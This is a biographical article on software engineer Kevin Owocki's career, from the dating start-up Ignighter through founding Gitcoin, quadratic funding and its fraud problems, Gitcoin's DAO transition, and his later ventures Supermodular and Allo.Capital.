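# Kevin Owocki's career: software engineer, Gitcoin founder, Supermodular and after

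## Engineering work and the founding of Gitcoin, to 2018

Kevin Owocki is an American software engineer who in 2017 started Gitcoin, an online platform for funding open-source software and other goods that anyone can use for free. According to CoinDesk's 2023 speaker biography, *Kevin Owocki*, Gitcoin had helped raise and distribute over $72 million. His career is of interest mainly because he has spent years testing, with real money, ways to fund things that markets tend to neglect.

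### Ethereum, public goods and open source

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single company controls the entries. Ethereum is a blockchain that also runs programs, called smart contracts, which can hold money and pay it out under rules that anyone can inspect. The money is ether (ETH), Ethereum's own currency, or one of the many other tokens that people issue on the network. Most of Owocki's work since 2017 either runs on Ethereum or serves the people who write software for it.

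A public good is something everyone can use whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Open-source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and change, is close to a pure public good. Suppose a repair to a widely used program takes $2,000 worth of work and would save fifty companies $200 each. Together they would save $10,000, but no single company has a reason to spend $2,000 to save $200, and each can hope that another will pay. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and it usually delays the repair.

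In *Gitcoin*, a 2018 Software Engineering Daily podcast episode with Owocki, the host said that in practice companies depend on code that outsiders maintain, the code accumulates shortcuts and defects, and nobody is clearly responsible for cleaning it up. Owocki told Built In Colorado, a local technology site, in late 2017 that large projects have corporate sponsors, while people who run small and medium-sized ones work hard, find users, earn nothing and burn out. In June 2018 he said that open-source developers had always "had to live like paupers", which CoinDesk's *Meet the Dapp Market* called a bit of an exaggeration.

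### Web start-ups, 2008 to 2017

Owocki's biographies list a bachelor's degree in computer science, and *Kevin Owocki*, his profile on the recruitment site Wellfound, lists the University of Delaware as the school. Both details come from Owocki himself, though nothing contradicts them.

Owocki's first company was Ignighter, a website on which one group of friends could arrange to go out with another. Adam Sachs and Daniel Osit, two college friends in New York, came up with the idea because they wanted a less awkward way of meeting people than the blind date. They launched the site in August 2008 with Owocki, a mutual friend, according to The Caravan's *Casting the Net* (2012). The company spent that summer in Techstars, a programme that coaches young start-ups and introduces them to investors. Owocki treats Techstars as the start of his career in *A brief history of Gitcoin from 2017 - 2022*,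 which he posted on Gitcoin's forum around the end of 2021.

Ignighter had 50,000 registered users in the United States by the end of 2008, a modest number for a dating site. In the spring of 2009 Osit noticed visitors arriving from Asia, especially India, and in January 2010 the founders decided to run an Indian dating site instead, though none of them had ever been there. By February 2011, when the New York Times published *Ignighter, a Dating Site, Finds Love in India* (2011), almost two million people had signed up and 7,000 more were joining every day. The company had just raised $3 million. The full story, which the Deccan Herald reprinted, describes Owocki, then 26, as one of "the three founders", in charge of web development and programming. The Caravan's reporter met him that December in a barely furnished office in Mumbai and described him as the third partner and website developer.

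Owocki's Wellfound profile lists him as both founder and employee of StepOut, the name Ignighter took in early 2012. He was a co-founder who also built and ran the software, but the idea for the site was not his. On the same profile, he takes credit for scaling StepOut from 8,000 users to 5 million. *A Match Made in India* (2013), in Northwestern magazine, also gives a total of more than 5 million.

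Twoo, a dating site that belonged to Match.com, took over StepOut in September 2013. Northwestern magazine named Twoo as the buyer that year, but me.sh's *Kevin Owocki*, a profile of uncertain origin, names IAC, an American internet holding company. IAC was part of the same corporate family but was not the direct buyer. It held a majority of Meetic, a European dating company, which bought Twoo's Belgian owner in December 2012 for about $25 million, as The Next Web's *Meetic (IAC) buys Massive Media* (2012) reported. The part of that business outside Europe passed to Match.com's French company on 31 July 2013, according to Meetic's quarterly results. The reports of StepOut's sale mention no price, and what Owocki earned from it is unknown.

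Profiles are almost the only sources for the years after StepOut. On Wellfound, Owocki lists himself as director and then vice-president of engineering at Simple Energy for almost two years between 2013 and 2015. Built In Colorado's *Simple Energy* describes a company in Boulder whose software encourages people to use less energy. The me.sh profile adds that he managed 24 people there and oversaw a rewrite of the core systems, and that he also worked at Occipital, a computer-vision company, on data warehousing, management and Python programming. These details are plausible, but unlike those of the Ignighter years, they are not supported by press reports. He also lists himself as a founder of VayaFeliz, but the profile gives only the company's name.

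His biographies also differ on how long he worked on the ordinary web before he turned to blockchains. In a 2018 interview with the database company ObjectBox, he said ten years. Devcon's *Kevin Owocki*, a speaker page from October 2022, lists "15 years of engineering leadership experience", and CoinDesk's biography places the 15 years between his degree and the founding of Gitcoin. CoinDesk's version cannot be right, because Owocki was 26 in February 2011 and so about 17 in 2002, too young to have finished university and begun a 15-year career that ended in 2017. The Devcon figure is possible only if it includes his years at Gitcoin, up to 2022. Ten years, from about 2007 or 2008 to 2017, is the figure that fits his age and the press coverage.

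In those years Owocki hired about 40 engineers (over 45, according to Gitcoin's later application to MIT Solve, a competition for social enterprises) and came to think that recruiters added very little and often did harm. He also noticed that everything he or his colleagues built was based on open-source software. Gitcoin began as an attempt to act on both observations.

### From side projects to Gitcoin

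Owocki acquired cryptocurrency some years before he began working in the field. In the Stellar Development Foundation's 2020 interview *Open Source Funding and Remote Community Development with Kevin Owocki from Gitcoin*, he recalled getting his first Stellar tokens in "2013 or something like that", while he lived in New York. Stellar's network launched in 2014, so he was probably off by a year or so.

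Owocki also built projects in his spare time. His forum history lists a meditation app and a hunting app for virtual reality, an AI-driven program for trading cryptocurrency, a short spell with a blockchain hedge fund, and two tools called "adblock-to-bitcoin" and "youvegoteth". A few of these attracted some notice. Gitcoin's old "about" text, preserved on the translation site Weblate, links to WIRED for adblock-to-bitcoin and to a Forbes report on an Ethereum hackathon in August 2017. In 2026, a developer who had met him at an Ethereum hackathon still remembered his "You've Got ETH days". None of the projects became a business. Owocki wrote that he found Gitcoin by trying things methodically and failing. He told the Stellar interviewer that maintaining ten or fifteen projects had taught him to work out what a community needs before working out how to earn money from it.

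Owocki built the first version of Gitcoin in his basement in the summer of 2017, funding it with money he had made in that year's cryptocurrency boom. Nathan Sobo was his partner for two or three weeks, then signed over all rights to the project. Gitcoin opened to the public in September 2017, according to the company's announcements and press coverage from late that year, though one line of Owocki's forum history gives the month as November.

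The record for 2017 supports one founder, Owocki, and a brief collaborator, but Owocki later offered others the title of co-founder. He described the agreements in *Knowledge Transfer* (2022). He offered the title to his first four hires on condition that they stay full-time for four years, and none of them did. Around the time Gitcoin left ConsenSys, in 2021, he offered it on the same terms to Scott Moore, who had joined in May 2018, and Kyle Weiss, who had joined in November 2020. By August 2022 he counted himself, Moore and Weiss as the co-founders, though some months earlier, in the forum history, he had called Vivek Singh, an early employee, "my cofounder". In May 2025 he added a note that he no longer recognised Moore as a co-founder, because of a dispute over who owned a project called PublicWorks.fm.

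### How a bounty worked

Gitcoin's first product was the bounty, a sum of money offered for a stated task. Bounties depended on GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. Each project there has a list of "issues", public notes about bugs to fix or features to add, and outsiders can propose a change to the code by sending a "pull request".

Software Engineering Daily gave the example of a $25 bounty for fixing a bug. The funder attaches the offer to the issue and locks $25 of ether in a smart contract. The task then appears in Gitcoin's Bounty Explorer, a public index of funded work. A developer claims it, writes the fix and submits a pull request. The funder reads the code and, if it meets the description, releases the ether to the developer.

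The smart contract held the money in place of a middleman. Owocki liked to compare this with Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, which uses a separate company to hold clients' payments in escrow; Gitcoin never had access to the funds. The funder still decided whether the code was good enough, so a developer could do the work and have it rejected. Gitcoin addressed this risk through reputation, with public profiles and star ratings for both sides. By 2020, according to Owocki's figures, funders and developers completed 80 per cent of bounties and cancelled the rest, and about one in two hundred ended in a dispute that came to Gitcoin's staff.

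In Gitcoin's launch announcement, *Gitcoin Launches to Push Open Source Forward for the Web3 Generation*, Owocki promised that job hunters could try working with a team before committing to it, that contributors could earn a living wage from open source, and that recruiters would no longer be involved. He told Built In Colorado that he wanted to "do for software development what Uber did for taxi cabs". He described a developer waking up, swiping through a few issues, choosing one and being paid by evening. Yet within weeks of that comparison, he also wrote on Gitcoin's blog that too many jobs in the sharing economy were exploitative.

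Owocki later came to share the worry about bounties. He wrote in the forum history that they resembled gig work, were too transactional to give anyone stability, and did not match how many contributors worked. He dates this realisation to 2017, which would be within about three months of the launch, although in 2018 he was still presenting the marketplace as the core product. Bounties were also limited as a way to fund public goods. They make it easy for one funder to pay one stranger, but somebody must still want the repair enough to cover the whole price, and none of the fifty companies that each stand to gain $200 would offer $2,000. Bounties suited tasks that mattered a good deal to a single paying user, but did little to reduce free riding.

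### ConsenSys and the crisis of December 2018

In the autumn of 2017, within a few months of Gitcoin's launch, ConsenSys agreed to fund the project and hired Owocki. Joseph Lubin, one of Ethereum's founders, had set up the company to build businesses on the network. Singh, who joined as Gitcoin's third employee and its first on the business side, explained in *Growing Gitcoin*, a post from early 2018, that a central "hub" supplied services to "spokes", small start-ups that ran themselves on ConsenSys's resources.

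ConsenSys gave Gitcoin money, staff and customers, and the customers may have mattered most. Until then, by Owocki's account, the only users were he and his friends in Colorado, and the team was one person working part-time. His late 2017 announcement, *Gitcoin Joins ConsenSys, Announces Pilot Projects*, named two trial partners: MetaMask, the maker of a widely used Ethereum wallet, and Truffle, which made tools for programmers. He described the trials as experiments and expected some to fail. One would test whether small tips build relationships between developers, and the other whether bounties speed up a project, at what price and for which kinds of task. He also stressed that Gitcoin was not holding a token sale, at a time when many crypto projects were raising money that way. He later thought Gitcoin would probably have failed without ConsenSys.

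Gitcoin grew in 2018 but remained small. It had about 7,000 users when Owocki spoke to ObjectBox, and he called it "still a small startup" that was working out its business model. According to Epicenter's podcast page *Gitcoin*, more than 200 projects had paid out over $340,000 in bounties by October, or very roughly $1,700 per project. The team also tried other ways to support developers. CodeFund placed non-tracking advertisements on the documentation pages of open-source projects, and Gitcoin Grants let supporters pay a developer by subscription. Almost nobody used Grants until 2019, when Gitcoin rebuilt it around quadratic funding, a rule for matching many small donations.

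Gitcoin depended on the price of ether. In 2018 Owocki argued to developers that the boom had left "billions of dollars chasing too few developers". His customers were Ethereum projects, many of the bounties were paid in ether, and ConsenSys, according to a rumour he repeats, funded itself from its ether holdings. Ether fell about 94 per cent, from a peak of about $1,400 to about $80 in December 2018.

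ConsenSys began to reorganise that month and confirmed that it was cutting about 13 per cent of its staff. In the forum history, Owocki wrote of belt-tightening and of "existential questions" over the next two years. The only account of how close Gitcoin itself came to closing is his own, in *[temp check] gtc retrospective*, a post he wrote from memory in July 2026, more than seven years later. He recalled that Gitcoin had a "spinout shepherd", apparently someone to see it out of ConsenSys, and had been told it had three months of capital left.

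## Gitcoin Grants, the token and his departure, 2019 to 2022

Gitcoin got through the years after December 2018 on two products, hackathons and Gitcoin Grants. The hackathons were online programming contests with prizes from sponsors, and they brought in revenue when ConsenSys badly wanted it. Gitcoin Grants used a new matching rule that came from an economics paper. In Axios' *Public goods devotee pushes green pill in crypto* (2022), Owocki recalled expecting that some of the money in crypto would reach software developers, without knowing how.

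### Quadratic funding

In 2018, Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, and the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl published *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. The paper proposed that a sponsor who wants to pay for public goods but does not know which ones people need could let many small donors steer the money. Scott Moore wrote in the foreword to Gitcoin's impact report that the company came across the paper a month after its release and began to implement it.

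A project's ideal total is calculated by adding up the square roots of its individual donations and squaring the sum. The sponsor provides the difference between that total and what donors gave as a match. If the matches for all projects exceed the matching pool, the sponsor scales them all down by the same factor.

| | Donations | Sum of square roots | Ideal total | Unscaled match | Share of a $900 pool |
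|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 25 × $4 = $100 | 25 × 2 = 50 | 50² = $2,500 | $2,400 | $800 |
| Project B | 4 × $25 = $100 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 20² = $400 | $300 | $100 |

Both projects raise $100, but A has more donors. The unscaled matches add up to $2,700, three times the pool, so each project receives a third of its match.

The square roots are there to remove the incentive to free ride. If one of A's donors gives a cent more, A's ideal total rises by about 25 cents. With a full match, that donor has a reason to keep giving while an extra dollar for A is worth more than four cents to her. When it is worth four cents to each of the 25 donors, it is worth a dollar to them together, so people who think only of themselves stop giving at the point that is best for the group. The same rule could fund the $2,000 repair that would save fifty companies $200 each. If every company gave 80 cents,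 the ideal total would be $2,000, of which the companies would pay $40 and the sponsor $1,960. In a case like this, the donations serve mainly to show what people value.

Few sponsors can afford full matches. Buterin and colleagues showed that when the sponsor pays only a fixed fraction of the full match, donors stop giving too early, but by about the same factor for every project with many supporters. If the sponsor pays a third, donors stop while another dollar would still be worth about three dollars to the project's users. With no match, the shortfall grows with the number of users. The argument also assumes that donors do not worry about where the matching money comes from and that the sponsor can tell one person from another.

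### Fake donors and bought ones

The last assumption is the weak point. A single donor who gives $100 earns no match, because the square of the square root of 100 is just 100. If she opens 25 accounts and sends $4 from each, the formula counts her as 25 donors, the same number as project A has. This is a Sybil attack. Suppose she does this for her own project, which competes with A and B for the $900 pool. She gets back her $100 plus a match of about $424, while A's match falls from $800 to $424 and B's from $100 to $53.

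Buterin and colleagues gave an example in which one person poses as 20 people and doubles her money, even though the sponsor pays only a tenth of the full match. They wrote that the system "simply cannot get off the ground" without reasonable control of fraud, and recommended identity checks, audits of small groups that receive large sums, and heavy fines.

They were less sure how to stop real people from conspiring, but they noticed that conspirators have a reason to cheat each other. Suppose 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project, again with matches at a tenth, and share the $1 million that the formula produces. Each profits by $9,000, but a member who secretly gives nothing profits by $9,801. A conspiracy or a bribe works only if somebody can check who gave what, and on Gitcoin anybody could see who had donated to which project.

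Both problems became serious in the ninth round, in early 2021. Gitcoin described the beginnings of what was probably fraud by bots. Buterin (2021), in *Gitcoin Grants Round 9*, reported that over 15 per cent of contributions were probably fraudulent. Gitcoin calculated every project's match with and without the suspicious donations, paid the higher figure and covered the difference, about $33,000, from its own treasury.

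That was cheap, but Buterin doubted it could last. Gitcoin had to keep its detection software secret so that attackers could not adapt to it. If Gitcoin began removing suspicious donations, a small closed group would in effect be adjusting the results by its own judgement, which a formula is supposed to prevent. He wanted Gitcoin to match donations only from people who had shown that they were unique.

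Buterin also worried about an accidental form of vote buying. Maskbook, a software project, had issued a token and given some to everyone who had donated to the project in earlier rounds. He thought Maskbook had done nothing wrong, and it agreed to close its grant. But if such gifts became common, people would donate to whichever projects seemed likely to issue a token, and the formula would magnify those donations as if they were signs of public benefit. His long-term remedy was MACI, an encryption system that works like a secret ballot. Donors cannot prove which project they supported, so nobody can reliably reward them for it. Gitcoin would lose its public lists of who backed what, and he did not expect MACI to be ready for the next round.

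By the fifteenth round, in September 2022, Gitcoin was using Passport, a tool that let donors link other online accounts to show that they were real people. Those who did so could earn a matching bonus of up to 150 per cent. Such checks can count against honest newcomers. In a reply to Owocki's *[temp check] gtc retrospective*, a developer who had raised money for ICDevs.org, a group working on a rival blockchain, recalled that the matching algorithms did not recognise the group's donors well because few of them used Ethereum regularly.

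### Fifteen rounds

Gitcoin held its first quadratic round in February 2019. According to Owocki, open-source projects received $38,000, with $25,000 from the pool and $13,000 from about 200 donors. (Gitcoin once gave the total as $44,000.) Annual volume grew from $0.7 million in 2019 to $2.8 million in 2020, $13.2 million in 2021 and $21.4 million in 2022, according to Gitcoin's website.

The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network's development, paid for most of the first six pools. Crypto companies and investors took over from the seventh round. This history comes from *Social contract of the gitcoin public goods treasury*, a 2026 forum post that its writer compiled with Claude, an AI model, and invited others to correct. In September 2020 Owocki announced that the pool would be held in a shared account. He was one of five keyholders, and any payment needed approval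 from three of them. His only stated condition was that the money was for public goods. By November 2021 the account held roughly $15 million.

Gitcoin (2022) reported that the fifteenth round, which ran after Owocki had left, would distribute almost $4.4 million to 1,495 projects. Sponsors supplied $3.1 million of this, and 39,750 donors gave the other $1.3 million. The round had more than three times as many donors as the ninth, but they gave slightly less than the ninth round's $1.38 million, so the average per donor fell from about $115 to $33. Wider participation, falling crypto prices and people using several accounts could each explain the fall.

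The rounds also moved away from the pure formula. In the twelfth round, no project could receive more than 2.5 per cent of the pool. Ten of 758 projects reached that limit, and the extra $414,000 that the formula would have given them went to the rest. By the fifteenth, Gitcoin was running 17 rounds at once, many for sponsors who chose the theme, such as climate or decentralised science.

Many grantees became well known, including Uniswap and 1inch, which run services for trading tokens; WalletConnect, which links wallets to applications; Optimism, which makes Ethereum transactions cheaper; and Prysmatic Labs, whose software helps to run the Ethereum network. Gitcoin also lists organisations from outside crypto, such as the Tor privacy project and the Internet Archive. It says it helped to launch some of the projects on its list, which is easy to believe of 1inch, whose founders had been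 sleeping at hackathon venues before a $50,000 grant. However, being on the list does not show that a project needed the money. Gitcoin also raised money for itself through the grants. Its core team came third in the ninth round, with about $63,000, according to its archive.

Outside assessments differ on how well this worked. Buterin and Mancini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding in Ethereum*, concluded after five rounds that the money had gone to genuine public goods, often ones earlier funders had missed. Buterin was judging his own formula, but he also measured turnover among the ten best-funded projects. Around 40 to 50 per cent of them changed from one round to the next, which he considered a healthy balance between steady income for old projects and openness to new ones.

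Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, found a more basic limit in Gitcoin's data. Donors tended to spread small sums over many projects, the pattern that makes matches grow fastest. The full matches therefore used up the pool early in each round, and after that one project could gain more matching money only at the expense of another. He also found many pairs of projects backing each other, which might reflect friendship or an exchange of favours. *Some thoughts on quadratic funding*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the drawbacks of quadratic funding make it unattractive for most philanthropy.

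### How much money?

Gitcoin and Owocki have published totals from $50 million to $72 million for roughly the same period. The most useful starting point is a lower figure, the roughly $38 million through quadratic funding over four years that Cervone counted in *A longitudinal assessment of Gitcoin Grants impact on open source developer activity*. Gitcoin's yearly figures for 2019 to 2022 add up to the same sum.

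The $50 million figure also includes other income. A breakdown Gitcoin made in April 2023, which excludes bounties and hackathons, totals $53 million. That includes $11 million in Akita, a joke currency that Buterin donated, and $3.5 million from sales of digital collectibles. Without those two items, the total is again between $38 million and $39 million. These figures count money raised, and Gitcoin had not paid out all of it, since the pool still held some Akita at the end of 2024. Cervone counts $22 million in matching funds and $16 million in donations, while Gitcoin's breakdown has almost exactly the reverse, so one of them has probably swapped the two.

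The larger figures are running totals that seem to include bounties and hackathon prizes as well as grants. By the end of 2020, Gitcoin had paid developers over $10 million, only $4.8 million of it through Grants. The running total was $57.8 million in May 2022, $64 million in August and $69 million after the fifteenth round. Owocki's 2026 retrospective gives $72 million "across 15 rounds", but Gitcoin's standard description of itself gives $50 million for the same 15 rounds, and Owocki's *Gitcoin Platform Evolution* gives more than $64 million for eight years. Around $70 million is plausible for all of Gitcoin's products up to late 2022, but $38 million is much better supported for Grants alone.

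### Leaving ConsenSys and launching a token

By Owocki's account, Grants and hackathons grew by about 30 per cent a quarter for much of 2019 and 2020, while he tried and failed to raise money for the company. Then crypto prices recovered, and in January 2021 investors became interested. Gitcoin announced an $11.3 million investment, led by the crypto fund Paradigm, that allowed it to leave ConsenSys. The independent company took the name Gitcoin Holdings.

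Gitcoin was already planning to give up control. On 25 May 2021 it launched GTC, a token whose holders can vote on the organisation's decisions, and a DAO, a group that governs a shared treasury through such votes. MEDLab, a research group at the University of Colorado, reports that 15 per cent of the tokens went free to people who had already used Gitcoin. Holders who did not want to follow every decision could delegate their votes to stewards. In *A brief history of Gitcoin from 2017*, Owocki justified the change by arguing that power is legitimate only if the people under it consent. He has since said that GTC was designed to have no economic value, though it launched during a boom and soon traded at a high price.

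The DAO organised its work in "workstreams", teams with their own budgets and leaders. Anyone could propose one. One workstream dealt with fraud, and another, Moonshot Collective, built prototypes. It was less clear what the new voters should control. During a dispute over the twelfth round, a steward who posts as lefterisjp pointed out that sponsors, not GTC holders, had funded the matching pool. The pool stayed separate from the DAO's treasury, and Gitcoin took no cut of it.

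### "A DAO has no CEO"

On 8 February 2022 Owocki posted *A DAO has no CEO* on Gitcoin's forum. He wrote that he had been chief executive of Gitcoin until 24 May 2021, and that from the next day he was chief executive of Gitcoin Holdings and only a participant in the DAO. Holdings had created the DAO but was distinct from it. He thought that the two should separate as far as possible and that control, or even the appearance of it, had become a liability.

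He wanted to step back as soon as he responsibly could, but Grants still ran on a centralised platform that he had, in his words, "foolishly built". He did not yet know how to make room for new leaders and still catch them if they failed, or how to stop them from becoming entrenched in turn. He admitted that Gitcoin had become a large part of his identity and that he had taken it badly when he left his last company with millions of users, presumably StepOut. He promised to stay as founder for as long as the DAO needed him.

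The most detailed reply to *A DAO has no CEO* came from Jon, a co-founder of ShapeShift, a crypto company that had already turned itself into a DAO. He advised Owocki to "rip the band aid off", because no moment would ever feel right, and to let some things fail so that others could learn. He recommended fixed terms to prevent entrenchment, which at ShapeShift usually lasted four to six months. A Gitcoin contributor objected that someone on such a term would see at most two grants rounds, and that organisations without institutional memory repeat their mistakes. The same contributor thought Owocki's retreat was already encouraging teams to decide more for themselves, but noted that the major projects were still mostly his ideas.

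### "Passing the Torch"

Owocki left the DAO's leadership later in 2022. He explained the terms in a forum post, *Passing the Torch*, when the legal transfer was about to close.

The Gitcoin Foundation, a new legal entity that was to defer to the DAO's leaders, received what Owocki called the charitable assets: Gitcoin Grants, the DAO's treasury and the intellectual property. Gitcoin Holdings kept the businesses that earned money, which were virtual events, merchandise, and media such as books and podcasts. It could sell services to the Foundation, on terms the Foundation would set, and use the Gitcoin brand for another 18 months. The division was logical, but it left the DAO with a programme that cost money to run and took no fees from its matching pool. The hackathons that had helped Gitcoin when money was short went elsewhere.

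Owocki resigned as a leader of Moonshot Collective, his remaining post in the DAO, and recommended Kyle Weiss and Chase Dragan to replace him. He would take no role at the Foundation, and Holdings would withdraw from the DAO's coordinating group. To prepare, he had written more than 119 forum posts recording what he knew about Gitcoin.

Owocki hoped that leaving voluntarily would send a signal about the DAO's culture. He argued that an organisation that began as a company has to work at spreading power, and he wanted the DAO's leaders to keep finding people smarter than themselves and handing over to them. When members thanked him, he replied that people overrate a founder's part in both successes and failures.

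Owocki kept some ties to the DAO. He distinguished between leaving the DAO and leaving its "leadership", and wrote that the two sides still had to work out what that meant in practice. He would help when the DAO's leaders asked him to, and Holdings, soon to be renamed Supermodular, might pitch projects to the DAO.

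## Supermodular, public writing and the return to Gitcoin, 2022 to 2025

After the separation in 2022, Owocki still had Gitcoin Holdings and the businesses that the DAO had not taken. He turned the company into a venture studio, a firm that starts several projects and backs them until they can support themselves. He first called it web3studio, then Supermodular. By October 2022 it was a studio "built on top of Gitcoin", according to Bankless' *Devcon #7* (2022), a podcast episode in which he introduced it.

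### Supermodular

The original plan had seven parts, according to *web3studio*, an outsider's summary. One was SimpleGrants, a quadratic funding tool that would take dollars through the payment company Stripe, so a town or club could run a funding round without using crypto. Others included certificates for good works, applications that resist fake accounts, a social network based on quadratic funding, and a book called "How to DAO".

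By Owocki's count, the studio ran 46 experiments in 14 months. Many were small tools, such as one for setting up a grants round in a single click and another for mapping who had donated to what. Much of this work used Gitcoin's software, which anyone could build on without asking, and Supermodular did a few pieces under a services contract with Gitcoin. The two organisations were legally separate, but even Supermodular's own staff could confuse them. In a March 2023 press release, Supermodular wrongly claimed an investment in Grants Stack, Gitcoin's software for organisations running their own rounds. Because of this error, CoinDesk had to correct its profile of Owocki, *Gitcoin's Owocki Says Crypto Can Regenerate the World* (2023).

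The same press release highlighted two real investments. Buidlbox, which Owocki spelled Buildbox, is a hackathon platform that grew out of Gitcoin's own bounties and contests. Hypercerts are digital certificates that record a piece of work, who did it and when. A funder can buy a share of one after the work is done, and so pay for results rather than promised work.

Buidlbox soon became the studio's main focus. Irina Marinescu, who had been Gitcoin's general counsel during the separation, co-founded and ran Buidlbox. According to Rehash, a podcast that interviewed her, Buidlbox launched in February 2023, and Supermodular decided around then to work only on it. The change was probably more gradual, since the studio was still releasing other projects that spring. At the end of August 2023, Owocki announced that Supermodular would become Buidlbox and that he was leaving the company. HackQuest,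 a site that teaches blockchain programming, bought Buidlbox two years later, as Stojan (2025) reported in *HackQuest Acquires BuidlBox to Accelerate Web3 Developer Ecosystem Growth*.

### The argument about coordination

Owocki was by then better known for his ideas than for the studio. He posts as "owocki" on X, GitHub and Gitcoin's forum, uses kev.eth as his Ethereum name, and keeps a personal website and blog. In 2022 he started the GreenPill podcast and published the book *GreenPilled: How Crypto Could Regenerate the World*. The podcast had featured about 150 guests by the time he left Supermodular, and it led to a network of local groups. *How to DAO*, which he co-wrote, came out in 2025, about three years after it appeared in the studio's plan.

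His central argument is that many social problems are coordination failures, in which each person acts sensibly but everyone ends up worse off than if they had acted together, as when the fifty companies each wait for another to pay for a software repair. Owocki thinks that better funding rules can change what it makes sense for each person to do, and that blockchains make such rules easy to write, test and inspect. In *Onchain Capital Allocation*, a talk at an Ethereum conference in November 2024, he applied this idea to everything from paying bills to funding large organisations.

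He divides crypto projects into "degen" and "regen". "Degen" is crypto slang for reckless gambling, and he uses it for schemes that move money from late buyers to early ones. "Regen", or regenerative, projects leave people with more than they started with. He told CoinDesk that he wanted to move money, talent and attention from degen projects to regen ones. His talk that month was about how crypto *can* regenerate the world, and he said he hated being put on panels that claimed it already did, given the harm done by Sam Bankman-Fried of the failed exchange FTX and Do Kwon of the failed blockchain Terra.

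CoinDesk's reporter wrote that "funding things that fund things" was fine, but that it was hard to see what this would change for anyone outside the crypto industry. Most of Gitcoin's best-funded grantees built crypto infrastructure, and Supermodular's main investments did the same or raised money for it. Gitcoin had helped with a few experiments in universal basic income, but the best-known outside use of regenerative crypto was trading carbon credits as tokens, which critics thought had made a flawed market worse. Owocki conceded that carbon credits came with "baggage" that hurt the movement.

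Owocki also argued that FTX could not have become insolvent if it had been a DAO, because customers would have seen their deposits leave. The reporter doubted that regulators would take legal theory from a software engineer. The claim itself is too strong. Public accounts would have made the theft of deposits much harder to hide, but they do not make a business financially sound. Terra collapsed even though its transactions were on a public blockchain.

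Quadratic funding also doesn't settle who will supply the money. It can help sponsors spend well, but it gives them little reason to spend. Owocki (2024) made an optimistic case for it in a TED talk, *How quadratic funding could finance your dreams*. TED's description gives the example of a $1 donation that brings a cause $100. The arithmetic works if 50 people have already given $1 each, because one more $1 donation raises the project's ideal total from $2,500 to $2,601. A sponsor still has to provide the extra $100. In 2026, Owocki wrote that the market for public goods funding had "completely evaporated" as investors moved to AI.

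### The 2023 return

Owocki posted *I Intend to Return To Gitcoin* on Gitcoin's forum on 5 September 2023, a week after announcing that he would leave Supermodular. It was a bad time for the project. He wrote that he would work on Gitcoin again, "Not forever, and not in the role I was in in the past."

Fernau described the complaints in *Gitcoin Founder Kevin Owocki To Return*. In May, Gitcoin had announced a round with diversity criteria, and many people in crypto objected to judging teams partly by their members' identities. Gitcoin had also accepted $500,000 over 12 months from the oil company Shell for its climate rounds. Martin Köppelmann, co-founder of the crypto company Gnosis, called Gitcoin "almost unusable". David Mihal, a past grantee who still admired the project, said that recent rounds had rejected him for no apparent reason and that the software had always been "super buggy".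 GTC had lost more than 95 per cent of its value from its peak of $22.37.

Owocki did not mention any of this directly in his post, writing only that some people thought Gitcoin was doing well and others thought the market had passed it by. His readers were more direct. One hoped he would protect the project's integrity and complained that its leaders had kept Shell despite the backlash.

The advice he reported was just as divided. Some people had told him they really needed him back, while others had said he was "a bull in a china shop", should spread out the votes delegated to him, or should become "more conscious in leadership". They also disagreed about which product was Gitcoin's future: Passport, the identity checker; Grants Stack; Allo Protocol, a set of smart contracts for distributing pooled money; or PGN, a blockchain whose fees would go to public goods. He proposed to bring these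 groups' views together.

Owocki told Blockworks, in *Gitcoin's co-founder wants to return from the sidelines*, "I'm not returning as some ..." He planned to write an "endgame" for Gitcoin, borrowing the term from Rune Christensen, founder of the lending project MakerDAO, who had used it for his own sweeping reorganisation. "It's not going to be my vision," Owocki said of the Gitcoin version, which would come from the members.

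In a follow-up post, *Hey Owocki, hows the return to Gitcoin going?*, Owocki called his return a "mixed bag". He had a team of five, including himself, but no clear job. He counted eight to ten small roles he could fill, but no large one that anybody could hold him accountable for. He had wanted to propose a new workstream but was told there was no appetite or budget for it. He was sure he did not want to be chief executive or executive director.

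He expected to leave again when his budget ran out, around the summer of 2024. Other founders had told him that a founder can leave a DAO and come back several times, becoming less central each time, and he thought he might do the same. He also warned against a "cult of personality" and offered a small digital badge to any contributor who told him he was wrong. He ended up staying and became more central than at any time since 2022.

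### Allo.Capital

In late 2024 Owocki asked on the forum whether Gitcoin's grants programme and Allo Protocol still belonged in one organisation. He thought that pursuing two competing goals had left both less focused. Forum members replied warmly, and in January 2025 he announced a separate company in *[ANNOUNCEMENT] Introducing Allo.Capital*. He would work there full-time while remaining a Gitcoin steward.

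Allo.Capital was to build tools for "capital allocation", which he defined as spending money to achieve an outcome. His bet was that within ten years people would hold tens of trillions of dollars in assets on blockchains, and that whoever made the software for distributing them would do very well. The early products were more modest:

- AlloKit gave developers ready-made parts for building funding tools.
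- Cookie Jar let small groups pay their contributors from a shared pot.
- Deep Funding, an experiment with Vitalik Buterin and others, looked for ways to pay for the software that other software depends on.
- InfiniteRegen.AI tested an AI agent that allocated money.

Gitcoin was the first backer. Allo's *[PROPOSAL] 2025 Budget* asked the DAO for $2.0 million, payable in GTC, with half for Allo's own team and $400,000 for contractors. In return, Gitcoin would get "potential equity" and a share of any future token, on terms still to be settled. The sample milestones were also unfinished, including one to grow the number of active proposals "from X to Y".

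Owocki told voters how earlier spin-outs had gone, and the record gave them some reason for caution. KERNEL, an educational programme, had used $500,000 of Gitcoin's money, and in return Gitcoin had a handshake agreement on 24 per cent of a token that might never exist. Public Works had spent between $400,000 and $1.4 million, and two years later nobody had signed its terms. Passport had cost nearly $3 million, counting a year of forgone revenue, and was the one clear success. Owocki supported the Allo request but abstained from the vote because he worked for the company. Token holders approved the request by 2.76 million votes to about 3,400, and the DAO made the transfer on 4 March 2025.

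None of the products found enough users or revenue to grow. In late 2025 Owocki tried to turn the company into a venture fund that would invest in projects Gitcoin discovered. He explained in his fourth-quarter stakeholder update that Gitcoin might have made 100 to 300 times its money if it had invested in the standout projects of earlier rounds instead of only giving them grants (Gitcoin, 2025). The estimate is a poor guide to what a fund could earn, because it is based on winners picked in hindsight, and Owocki did not expect such returns from the same kind of project again.

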